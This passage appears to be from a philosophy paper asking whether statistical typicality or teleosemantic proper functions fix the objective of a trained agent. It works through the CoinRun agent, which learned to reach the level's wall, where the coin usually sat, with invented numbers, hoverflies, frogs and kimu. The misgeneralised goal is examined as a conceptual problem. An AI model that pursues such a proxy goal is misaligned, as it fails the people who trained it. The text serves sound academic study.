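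Doctors compare both sexes with young women because men and women with the same measured density have about the same risk of fracture, and many doctors think it unreasonable to give different diagnoses to people at equal risk. The cut-off was a compromise too. Under it, about 30% of women past the menopause had osteoporosis, which was close to their lifetime risk of a fracture. The WHO had also considered setting the cut-off two standard deviations above the average for patients who had already broken bones, which would have made the reference class consist entirely of people with the disease.

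Boorse's possible answer for older women was that if young adulthood is the last proper stage of human life, everybody older should be compared with young adults. He recognised that this would make menopause a disease, which medicine does not seem ready to accept. This answer also gives no reason to compare men with women.

Doctors use more varied reference classes for children. Binney (2024), in *Reference-Class Problems Are Real*, reports that when they diagnose low bone density, they consider puberty, body size, muscle mass and "bone age" (the maturity of the skeleton), as well as age and sex. Size matters partly because the usual scan measures bone mineral per unit of area, which makes small bones look less dense than they are.

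A 14-year-old girl whose puberty is late may have bone density that is low for her age but ordinary for her stage of puberty. Comparing her with girls at the same stage avoids a false alarm if she is just a late developer, but it could hide the problem if a bowel disease is both delaying her growth and weakening her bones. To choose the right comparison, a doctor needs some idea of which children are ill. Binney argues that doctors calibrate their reference classes to what they already know about health and disease, and also choose them for practical reasons such as predicting fractures.

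A defender of Boorse could reply that these doctors are estimating risk, not applying the concept of disease, and Boorse did distinguish theoretical from practical health. This reply would protect his theory from the examples, but it would also weaken his appeal to medical usage to justify his reference classes. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know how often an agent will fail after release should test it on the levels it will meet then. That is a good reason to choose those levels as the reference class for the prediction, but the reason comes from what the engineer wants to predict.

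### Quail, pheasants and Millikan's local information

Ruth Millikan, whose account of natural signs Shea set out to develop, faced the same difficulty in the theory of information. In her work of the early 2000s, a sign carries "local information" if things of its type correlate, for some good reason, with things of another type within a limited region. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that the same tracks can therefore be signs of quail in one area and of pheasants in the next. The choice of region can also change how strong a sign is, as in Stegmann's footprint example.

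Suppose that quail made 95 of every 100 such tracks in a northern wood and 10 of every 100 in a southern wood, and that both woods have equally many of these tracks. Someone finds one on the path between the woods. The chance that a quail made it is 95% if the reference class is the tracks in the northern wood, 10% if it is those in the southern wood, and 52.5% if it is those in both.

Millikan held that a correlation counts as information only if it is strong enough to have influenced how animals use the sign, through natural selection or learning. Stegmann points out that this makes information depend on a user as well as on the two things that correlate. The correlation exists with or without a user, but it is information only for animals that have evolved or learned to use it.

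She also held that a track carries information about quail only if it is connected with quail in the usual way, so a stray pheasant's track in quail country carries none. On this view, information cannot be false. Stegmann objects that the quail's track and the pheasant's belong to the same type, which is correlated with quail, so if only the quail's track is informative, carrying information must involve more than correlation. Deciding which connection is usual again requires deciding which cases to count.

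According to Stegmann, Millikan eventually distanced herself from local information because of problems with reference classes and because it excluded singular events. Millikan (2012), in *Natural Signs*, instead treats natural information as an affordance, an opportunity the surroundings offer to a particular animal or species able to interpret it. Whether grass is food depends on the animal eating it, but it is an objective fact that cows can live on it and cats can't. Likewise, a track may be a sign of quail for a fox that never leaves quail country, even though it would be useless to one that roams more widely.

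Millikan presents this as a solution to the reference class problem, and it is a plausible one for an animal with a settled range. The CoinRun agent has no such range. If we count only the training levels, the coin and the wall always occur together. If we count everywhere people might later run the agent, nobody can say in advance what that includes.

Millikan's theory of content does not depend on solving this problem. In a 2007 reply to Shea, she argued that we do not need natural information to explain why behaviour succeeds when the representations behind it are true.

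### A thousand training levels

A few displaced coins in training separate the average success rates for the wall and the coin only slightly, so the verdict can turn on how we count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin is at the wall in 970 of 1,000 training levels and elsewhere in the other 30. The trained agent reaches the wall in 99% of levels of either kind. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent picks it up in passing 20% of the time. Its overall rate of getting the coin is

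$$0.97\times 0.99+0.03\times 0.20=0.9663,$$

or about 96.6%. With a threshold of 95%, both the wall and the coin count as typical outcomes. With a threshold of 98%, only the wall does. Among the 30 levels with displaced coins, only the wall counts at either threshold.

In a single run, the agent might pass a displaced coin and reach the bare wall. If the threshold is 98%, the agent has achieved its objective. If it is 95%, the agent has achieved one typical outcome and missed another, and the theory does not determine whether it has succeeded.

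Small changes in the mixture can also matter. If $w$ is the share of levels with displaced coins, the agent gets the coin at a rate of $0.99-0.79w$. At a threshold of 95%, the coin still counts as the agent's objective if there are 50 such levels in 1,000, but not if there are 51. One extra displaced coin could therefore change the agent's objective even if training produced exactly the same network, which is hard to believe.

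A defender could drop the threshold and say that the objective is whichever candidate the agent achieves most often. In this example, a single level with a displaced coin is then enough to make the wall the objective. But an outcome may also be frequent because it is easy. Suppose the coin lies just before a wide pit in another set of levels. The agent gets the coin in 97% of them, but often falls into the pit afterwards and reaches the wall in only 40%. If we count these levels, the objective is the coin, so an agent that takes the coin and then falls has succeeded. The same run is a failure if we count the original thousand levels, because the objective is then the wall.

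Most observers would discount the pit levels because they show how badly the agent jumps rather than what its objective is. This is sensible, but it relies on an idea of the objective. Someone who uses that idea to choose the levels, and then uses the levels to find the objective, is in the position Kingma described.

### Harmless and harmful choices

A statistical verdict depends on at least five choices, including the population and the threshold. The table shows how each choice affects the verdict about the coin in the thousand-level example.

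| Choice | Two possible settings | Effect on the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000 levels, or the 30 with displaced coins | Rate of 96.6% or 20% |
| Time window | The whole record, or the last 100 levels if all 30 displaced coins occur there | Rate of 96.6% or 75.3% |
| Threshold | 95% or 98% | Counts as typical, or doesn't |
| Weighting | Every level equally, or half the weight to each kind of level | Rate of 96.6% or 59.5% |
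| Grain of description | "Gets the coin", or "gets the coin or reaches the wall" | Rate of 96.6%, or at least 99% |

The grain of description causes a special difficulty. A broader description can never be less frequent than a narrower one that it includes, because

$$P(A\text{ or }B)\geq P(A).$$

A rule that favours frequent outcomes will tend to favour vague ones, so "coin or wall" will do at least as well as "coin" or "wall" alone. Comparing the agent with a program that presses buttons at random doesn't rule out "coin or wall", since the random program rarely reaches either. A statistical theory can exclude it only by further restricting which descriptions can be candidates.

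Dependence on such choices is not always a fault. The word "tall" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall. In the example, moving the threshold from 90% to 96% doesn't change whether the coin or the wall counts. Boorse could be relaxed about his own cut-off for a similar reason.

Two claims can give different answers without conflicting if each states its reference class. A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Similarly, the agent gets the coin in 96.6% of all levels and in 20% of levels with displaced coins.

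Parameter sensitivity becomes harmful when two settings that the theory permits give opposite verdicts on the same run, and the theory offers no reason to prefer either. The run in which the agent takes the coin and falls into the pit is an example. The agent clearly got the coin and clearly missed the wall, so the run isn't borderline in the way that a man of slightly above average height is borderline tall. The open question is which of these two outcomes determines whether the agent met its objective.

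One response is to accept an objective only if it stays typical under every reasonable setting. An objective that passed this check would deserve more confidence than one that depended on a single choice of setting, but someone would still have to decide which settings are reasonable. If they include the pit levels, the wall fails the check, and the coin fails on the levels where it is displaced.

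### What statistics can resolve for many predictions at once

Hájek's version of the reference class problem concerns the probability of a single proposition. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes this from the problem that arises when a statistical model makes predictions about many individuals.

In one example of the reference class problem for individuals, 1,000 people attended a rodeo but only 10 paid. Ten of the attendees were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout, and nobody else in the data is both. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with all the attendees, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) argues that treating these numbers as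 degrees of belief does not help, because the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations to use.

With many predictions, we can learn more from the data. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of returning within twelve weeks. A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for that class is within a small margin of the actual return rate. Both models may be consistent with every class checked so far and still disagree about many patients.

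Let $\epsilon$ be the margin that counts as a substantial disagreement. The hospital can form two groups, one of patients for whom the first model's prediction is higher by more than $\epsilon$ and one of patients for whom it is lower by more than $\epsilon$. If the models often disagree by more than $\epsilon$, at least one of these groups is fairly large. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one model's average is more than $\epsilon/2$ from the actual rate. Correcting that model's predictions for the group reduces its average squared error.

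The hospital can then repeat the procedure with the corrected models. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end, leaving two models that differ by more than $\epsilon$ for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of patients. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, ignoring constant factors, about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points would be enough if the squared error starts at no more than 0.1, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the hospital wants 95% confidence in the result.

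This is an advance because nobody has to identify the one correct class beforehand. The disagreement between the models shows which patients to examine next. The approach also answers the worry that arbitrary choices about individuals must make predictions for a whole population arbitrary too. Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that it does not solve the individual problem, so Alfred's case remains unresolved.

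For trained agents, the permitted fraction of disagreements, $\epsilon$, matters a great deal. In the example of the thousand levels, the coin is displaced in 3% of them. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, two models of the agent's behaviour could disagree about all of that 3% and still meet the guarantee. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.02 would rule this out, but would take about 840,000 data points by the same formula. In the original experiment, where the coin was never displaced in training, no number of training levels would be enough. An engineer who already suspects that displaced coins matter can test them directly, using far fewer levels.

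Even perfect predictions would not settle the content of the agent's objective. The procedure corrects a model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes. The hospital records which patients returned, and a game records whether the agent reached the coin. But nobody can record whether an outcome satisfied the agent's objective without already knowing what the objective was. Two observers could agree that the agent will reach the wall 99% of the time and pick up a displaced coin 20% of the time. One could still hold that it seeks the wall and usually succeeds, and the other that it seeks the coin but usually fails to recognise it away from the wall.

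## Proper functions: what a state was selected to bring about

If success rates cannot settle the CoinRun agent's objective, another kind of fact must, and one candidate is the reason the agent's inner states exist. Hearts typically both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping helps explain why hearts exist today. Pumping is therefore the heart's proper function, and the noise is a side effect. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that base content on such functions. On these theories, what would satisfy a desire depends on which effects of earlier desires of the same type explain why creatures still have them.

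### Functions that depend on history

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) roughly defines F as a proper function of an item if either of two conditions holds. The item may descend by copying from earlier items that did F, partly because of the copied features, and exist now because they did F. Or it may be the product of a device whose own function is to bring about F and which normally does so by making such items, in which case Millikan calls F a "derived" function. Karen Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers only physiology. On her definition, the proper function of a part is whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

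Derived functions allow for purposes that no ancestor had. A rat that falls ill soon after eating something will later avoid anything that tastes the same. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, imagines a rat that falls ill after eating soap. Avoiding that taste becomes one of its purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if an infection caused the illness.

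A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping because of its ancestry. Boorse could also call such a heart defective by comparing it with typical hearts, but Millikan objects that this comparison does not explain why the useless heart belongs in the same category. Typical members of a category may also fail to perform their function. For example, most mating displays might attract no mate and still have the function of attracting one. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan states that proper functions do not correspond to averages or regularities.

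Suppose that scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would have no proper function, because proper functions depend on history and this heart is not a copy of anything. Millikan accepts this result and compares her definition to the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, which nobody refutes by imagining a different liquid that looks like water. The comparison is reasonable for biological purposes, but she still has to give up treating identical systems alike, as the statistical view does.

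### Normal conditions

A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or without oxygen. Any account of a thing's dispositions therefore needs some background conditions, which writers often call "normal". Millikan asks what the word could mean. If it means the average conditions for mice, then sending every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space would make exploding the main thing Amos is normally disposed to do. If it means the best conditions for mice, those would include having no cats to run from.

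Her own answer is historical. A Normal condition is one that we have to mention to explain how earlier items of the type performed their function. Such conditions can be very rare. A sperm cell has to be near an egg to reach one, and hardly any sperm cells ever are. Reaching an egg is still their function, because only the cells that did so passed on the design of the tail. Their function therefore doesn't depend on what sperm typically do, which is die before reaching an egg.

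Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes the same point about vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear another monkey's eagle alarm. He supposes that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the alarms. Let a needless glance cost a monkey 1 unit of fitness and an unnoticed eagle 1,000 units, and let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is genuine. Looking up pays on average if

$$1000\,p>1.$$

If only 2% of alarms are genuine, looking up saves 20 units on average and loses 1, so selection will favour it. The whole benefit comes from the genuine alarms, which is why the function of looking up is to avoid eagles.

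Frequencies do matter in this example. If only one alarm in 5,000 were genuine, looking up would do monkeys more harm than good, and selection would tend to remove the response. A defender of the statistical view could therefore say that the function depends on a frequency. In one sense it does, because how often eagles came helps to explain why monkeys have the response at all. But what the response is for depends on which of its effects brought the benefit, and we can identify that effect without calculating how often it occurs.

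Normality can also be defined by explanation, without mentioning selection. *Normality Judgments* (Lavin, 2019) defends the view that a feature is normal for a kind if and only if an individual has the feature because it belongs to that kind. For example, an animal has stripes because it is a zebra. A feature can be normal in this sense without being common, and without anyone knowing how it evolved.

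Lavin's notion is broader than Millikan's. Being a sperm cell arguably explains why a particular cell died without reaching an egg, so dying may be normal for sperm even though it is not what they are for. The explanation also depends on the kind. A man's tremor may be due to his being a person with Huntington's disease and not to his being human. Lavin's definition concerns what is normal for a kind already named, so this dependence is no fault in it. But anyone who used the definition to decide when a system has failed would have to say which kind is relevant, and so would face Kingma's question again, even though the definition involves no counting.

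### Which rule a hoverfly follows

A record of past successes may seem insufficient to fix a single purpose, since it will fit many. Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in 1982, drawing on Wittgenstein. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. What the person is disposed to say next does not settle which rule they meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

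Millikan replies with the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts off to intercept passing females. Females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, so a simple rule produces an interception course. If the target's image is $\theta$ degrees off centre on the male's retina and moves across it at $\omega$ degrees per second, he should turn by

$$\theta-\frac{\omega}{10}\pm 180^\circ.$$

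For an image at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second, the rule gives a turn of 130 degrees. The fly inherited a mechanism that became widespread because it made his ancestors turn this way and so catch females. He does not need to represent the rule.

Suppose no female ever approached a male so that her image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase then also fits a "quoverfly" rule, which matches the hoverfly rule except that the male does nothing within that range. Millikan argues that following the quoverfly rule is not the male's purpose, because the exception plays no part in explaining why his ancestors succeeded. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of the fur, so its redness can be left out of the explanation.

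Millikan then supposes that all hoverflies have a blind spot for exactly those speeds. The quoverfly rule then fits everything normal hoverflies are disposed to do, as well as everything they have done. By Boorse's standard, the blind spot would not be a defect, because it is typical of the species. On Millikan's view, a male that ignores a female because of the blind spot fails to follow his own rule, since doing nothing never helped an ancestor reproduce.

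The fly's larger goal differs even more from what the fly usually does. Males chase pebbles, distant birds and almost anything else that makes an image of about the right size. They conform very reliably to the rule "chase everything that looks like this" and much less reliably to the rule "if you see a female, catch it". Only the second rule is one of their purposes, because only catching females ever produced descendants.

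The argument requires that the quoverfly rule be the simpler rule with an exception added, and not the other way round. Millikan acknowledges this, and says it depends on a distinction between natural and artificial properties that she does not try to defend. Most people will grant her the distinction, but the argument removes only conditions that contributed nothing to selection. Where several ordinary effects all contributed, as catching a female and fathering offspring did, it leaves them all in place.

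### What a desire was selected to produce

David Papineau applies the idea to desires, identifying a desire's satisfaction condition with "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The effect is the desire's purpose because some past process of selection favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, for producing it. The process may be natural selection, or learning within one creature's life, in which case the effect was a reward. A belief's truth condition is then, roughly, whatever condition guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires that motivate them.

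In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. Its desire for water is satisfied by luck, although its belief about the stream was false and did not perform its function.

Selection favours a desire because of a long series of effects, which leaves unclear which effect fixes the desire's content. A desire for food, for example, makes an animal move towards food, eat it, absorb nutrients and leave more offspring. Papineau argues that content depends on a desire's "specific function", the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce at the level of analysis where the desire is a component we do not break down further. A heart helps to carry oxygen round the body, but its specific function is to pump. If the blood carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault and the heart may be working perfectly. Likewise, a desire for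 water has performed its specific function once water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from doing any good.

This is a convincing reason to stop before nutrition and reproduction. It is less clearly a reason to stop at drinking, because walking to the water is an even more immediate effect. Papineau could reply that the desire alone does not produce the walking, since the animal's beliefs determine how it gets to the water. But the desire alone does not get the water into the body either. The answer also depends on how finely we divide the animal into components. According to the encyclopedia, it remains controversial whether specific functions fully solve the problem.

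Critics have also pointed to desires that the account does not seem to cover. If John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, there were no earlier desires of that type for selection to favour. People have long desired sunny weather, but the desire has never brought it about, and a desire to change the past cannot succeed. Selection would also hardly have favoured a desire to commit suicide.

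Papineau can answer that desires have parts. Basic desires and beliefs get their content from selection, concepts get theirs from their role in those basic states, and people can then combine the concepts in new ways. "Bury", "phone" and "tree" would each have a history even though John's desire has none. This seems the right kind of answer for humans, but nobody has worked it out in enough detail to be fully convincing, and it doesn't help with a system whose states lack reusable parts. Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, argues more generally that most philosophers assume, without good reason, that some version of the function-based account of desire will turn out to be correct.

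### Frog food, red things and snorf

Philosophers who agree on a creature's history may still disagree about the content of its states. A frog, for example, snaps at small, dark, moving things. Most of the ones its ancestors caught were edible insects, but a frog will also snap at a pellet on a wire.

Millikan starts from the mechanism that uses the frog's visual state, which she calls the consumer. Here the consumer is the mechanism that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. For that mechanism to succeed in the Normal way, food had to be present when the state occurred. The state therefore means that there is frog food at that place, and the frog that snaps at the pellet has made a mistake. The state is not about the light reaching the frog's eye, because light does not feed the frog.

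Neander objected that an infected fly would not have helped the frog either, nor would a healthy one with a crow standing nearby. The state might then seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing states with such specific content only if it received signals carrying information about infections and crows, which it does not. But if most flies are healthy, a small dark speck is some indication of uninfected food. To deny that the speck carries this information, Millikan has to say which correlations count as information, and therefore where they have to hold.

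Neander's own theory relies on what a system can respond to. A sensory system has a "response function" if selection favoured it for entering a certain state in response to a certain kind of thing. The frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but have never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. The state therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present.

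She adds a clause to rule out the light on the retina as the content. The frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round, so the content concerns the objects. On this theory the frog makes no mistake about the pellet, but frogs with certain kinds of brain damage do make mistakes when they snap at an experimenter's hand or their own legs.

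Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary creatures that are initially colour-blind, makes the same disagreement more vivid. A mutation causes some kimu to have a pleasant inner state when they see red things. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

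Pietroski says that the kimu see red and want to see red. Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf in that direction, because the absence of snorf is what mattered to the kimu's survival. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red, but a wish to see something red seems reason enough to climb it.

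The kimu that reaches the flag is a test case for satisfaction conditions, because its desire is satisfied if it wanted to see red, but it has failed disastrously if it wanted to avoid snorf. The dispute is about which link in the causal story fixes the content of that desire. All sides agree on the story itself, including why the mutation spread, and on how often kimu meet red things or snorf.

Neander offers her theory for perception, where scientists want to know how an animal picks out its prey. The theory does not directly specify what would satisfy a desire, so its good fit with the science of vision does not show that the kimu want to see red. Pietroski's flag is better evidence about the desire, since it shows which of the two candidate goals they would pursue when they cannot achieve both. But this evidence relies on their present dispositions, and the hoverfly argument was meant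 to show that present dispositions do not determine a creature's purposes.

### Robust and stabilised outcomes

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines a history of success with two facts about how a system works now. He starts from what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system only if it is robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A squirrel that reaches a bird feeder along different branches and in different winds meets this requirement. The outcome must also be "stabilised": producing it in the past must have contributed to evolutionary success, to learning, or to the survival of the individual organism. (Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation, but Shea sets it aside when he explains where content originally comes from.)

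He illustrates this with a simple vehicle that moves along a line. An inner register $r$ varies with the vehicle's position, and another, $t$, has a fixed value. The difference

$$\delta=t-r$$

drives the wheels until it reaches zero, which happens at a place T. There is a power source at T, and the vehicle is still running partly because it has recharged there before. If interference now makes it stop somewhere else, it has failed, and we can explain the failure by saying that $r$ misrepresented its position. Now suppose that an earthquake in a workshop had thrown the same vehicle together by chance. A random change that sent it to a different place would be neither a success nor a failure. Once it had recharged at T a few times, it would have something to fail at. Shea's history can thus be very short. Where an animal learns from a single experience, one past episode can explain why it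 behaves as it does.

The different kinds of stabilisation can conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new task function, although pressing the lever doesn't help the rat survive and puts it at an evolutionary disadvantage.

Besides task functions, Shea requires inner components that stand in useful relations to the world, often correlations. When the relation is a correlation, a component's content comes from the one that most directly explains how the system achieves its task functions, which need not be the strongest. The frog's state correlates more strongly with small dark things than with flies, but catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. Jerry Fodor had argued that if all the small dark things in a frog's past were flies, natural selection could not distinguish the two. Shea replies that selection is a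 causal process, and that the flies' being small and dark played no causal part in nourishing frogs.

The same reasoning applies to another of his examples, a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools. Almost all the pools in its habitat are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the look and smell of the plants. Spawning succeeds because of the water, so on Shea's theory the frog represents the water, and spawning in a pool outside a plant would not be a failure. The plant and the pool occur together almost as closely as the wall and the coin did in CoinRun, though whether training leaves a comparable causal history in a network is a separate question.

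For all their differences, the three theories use much the same history. They give these contents to the states of the tongue-darting frog and the kimu:

| Theory | What fixes the content | Frog | Kimu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan's | What had to be present for use of the state to succeed | Frog food | Fewer snorf this way |
| Neander's | What selection favoured the system for responding to | Something small, dark and moving | Something red |
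| Shea's | The correlation that explains a robust, stabilised outcome | A fly, or a flying nutritious object | The snorf-free direction |

Shea gives little weight to intuitions about such simple creatures. He argues that content should explain success and failure. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that are not flies, its hunting will go badly. The content "something small, dark and moving" doesn't explain why, because the toad is right every time by that standard. For an account of objectives, this is a strong point in favour of theories based on how a system uses a state.

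### The choices that remain

Millikan's theory depends on past successes, which may have come about in several ways. A gust of wind may occasionally have turned a male hoverfly in the right direction. Millikan excludes such cases by saying that the Normal explanation is the one that accounted for the bulk of the ancestors' successes. "The bulk" is a proportion, and the ancestors' successes are its reference class. But the theory itself specifies the class, and the proportion is rarely close to the borderline. If the nervous system accounted for 990 of 1,000 catches and the wind for 10, it makes no difference whether "the bulk" means 60% or 95%.

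Shea's correlations are also probabilistic and must hold within some region. His theory limits the choice of region because the correlation must help to explain how the behaviour became established, so it must have held where that happened. This restricts the region much more tightly than Shea's 2007 definition of information did by itself, but it does not determine the region's exact boundary.

How far back to look is a more serious choice. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but flying is not the function of a penguin's flippers. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection counts. Suppose a stripe on a fish survived for 9,000 generations because it hid the fish from predators, then for the last 1,000 because it attracted mates. If we look back 500 generations, its only function is to attract mates, but if we look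 back 5,000, it has both functions. There may also be periods when every fish has the stripe, so selection has no alternatives to remove. Peter Schwartz suggested that a trait keeps its function through such a period if it is still useful. How far back we look can change which functions we assign to a trait, much as the choice of a population can, although the number of generations is not a frequency.

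The theories also depend on sorting items into types. Whole animals can be sorted mostly by ancestry, since the offspring of mice are mice. It is harder to say which earlier desires are of the same type as a present one. A craving for honey might count as a desire for honey, for sweet things or for food. If we group it with all desires for food, a meal of nuts might satisfy it. We might find the right grouping by studying how the brain produces cravings, but not by surveying the cravings themselves.

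The outcome can also be described in more than one way. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan says that a biological device never has just one proper function, because each useful effect helps to bring about the next. Papineau tries to pick one effect from the series by appealing to specific functions, and Shea by preferring the most direct explanation. Even then, Shea finds nothing to decide whether the frog's state is about flies or about flying nutritious objects. He thinks this is the right result for such a simple creature, and Bergman (2024) also accepts some indeterminacy in theories of this kind. If the frog catches a nutritious flying beetle, its state was correct if it was about flying nutritious objects but mistaken if it was about flies, and counting the flies and beetles that frogs have eaten would not settle which description is right.

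## Whether training gives a network proper functions without relying on averages

The CoinRun agent has no ancestors, so if it has a proper function, that function must come from its training. Millikan, Papineau and Shea all hold that learning, as well as natural selection, can give a creature's states their functions, and several philosophers now extend this idea to neural networks. But training selects for whatever scores well on average over many situations. If a network's functions depended on those averages, the appeal to functions would be another version of the statistical view.

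### Learning from feedback

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, lists five elements that natural selection and learning from feedback share: an entity whose features can persist or change, an environment, inputs from the environment to the entity, outputs that affect the environment, and feedback that determines which features persist. In evolution, the entity is a population and the features are the traits of its members. In CoinRun, the entity is a network, and its features are its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the dispositions they produce. The inputs are pictures of the level, the outputs are button presses, and the feedback is either the 10 points or none.

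According to Butlin, a feature has a function when it has become stable because of one of its effects, and its function is to produce that effect. This definition needs some restriction. Boorse described a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but nobody thinks the leak's function is to poison people. Butlin follows Shea in listing the processes that can produce functions instead of giving a general formula. Learning from feedback is on the list because, like natural selection, it can build complex systems that reach the same outcome in varied circumstances. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also recommends Shea's theory for artificial systems, because it relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of earlier theories.

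Some AI alignment researchers have adopted a compact version of the same idea, in which a symbol is about whatever someone or something has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a territory and not the other way round, since the two match each other equally well but only the map was optimised to match. Objectives have the opposite direction of fit, so the corresponding proposal is that a system's objective is whatever training optimised the system to bring about.

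### Functions and goals

Butlin thinks a trained network can have a function without having goals, as a heart does. He says this of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which a network receives an input, gives an answer and then receives the correct answer. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The CoinRun agent's choices do affect what it meets next, and nobody tells it which button it should have pressed.

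Butlin explains how a system can learn under these conditions with a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$R+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received and $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every estimate starts at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the distance. The first time the system jumps onto a coin it earns 10 points, so its estimate for that jump rises to 5. On the next run, the step just before the jump earns nothing, but the formula gives $0+0.9\times5-0=4.5$, so the estimate for that step rises to 2.25. Over many runs, credit for the coin spreads back towards the start of the level.

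Actions that a system learns this way occur because of what they make possible later. Butlin thinks this gives the whole system a goal, whereas AlexNet only has features with functions. He also thinks that language models that have learned only to predict the next word lack goals, because their outputs during that training do not affect their later inputs. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons.

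On this account, whether a network has a goal depends on its history, which some people will find hard to accept. An engineer could record the CoinRun agent's choices and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy them. The copy might press the same buttons in every level, but Butlin would say that it has no goal, because its own learning was never sensitive to the results of pressing them. If both networks ran past a displaced coin, only the original could have failed to achieve its goal. Butlin accepts this kind of result, as Millikan does for the heart of a chance double.

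### One network and no rivals

Natural selection works on populations, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, adjusts a single network. Let $\theta$ be its weights and $L(\theta)$ its loss, a measure of how badly it performs. Each step replaces $\theta$ with

$$\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta),$$

where the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ is a small number. The gradient indicates how slightly different networks would perform, but nobody builds those networks, so they never compete with the real one.

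In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce prediction errors persist much as traits that increase fitness do. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this difference is irrelevant, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right that the changes need not be random, since dog breeders who could choose which mutations occurred could still breed dogs for herding.

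The lack of a population is a more serious difference. The philosopher Justin Garson offers a partial answer. On his theory, a trait can get its function from differential retention as well as differential reproduction. A young brain, for example, forms more connections between nerve cells than it keeps. Some connections last because of what they do, and these can have functions even though connections don't reproduce.

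Garson still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Without that requirement, the hardness of a rock on a beach would have the function of resisting the waves, because hard rocks outlast soft ones. A network's connections might be such a population. They all change in response to the same loss, so once some reliably bring the agent to the coin, the others have less to improve. If features that respond to the wall are enough to score the points early in training, the rest of the network is under little pressure to respond to coins. This is a kind of competition, but "retention" describes it only loosely, because gradient descent mostly reshapes connections and seldom removes them.

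Butlin and Shea count learning from feedback as a source of functions whether or not it is a form of selection, so they do not need to settle that question. They need only claim that some features are present because of what they did. Weights usually start at random values, and training may leave a few almost unchanged because they made no difference to the score. By that standard, those weights have no function, even though they are in the finished network.

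*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that a history of selection can settle what a state is about only if the system already makes organised use of that state, so selection cannot explain how representation begins. At the start of training, the CoinRun agent's inner states produce little more than random button presses, so a function has hardly any organised use to depend on. But this objection mainly concerns when a network first has contents, and it does not show that a network that reliably crosses whole levels lacks them. Butlin already holds that reinforcement learners become agents gradually.

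### What earned the points

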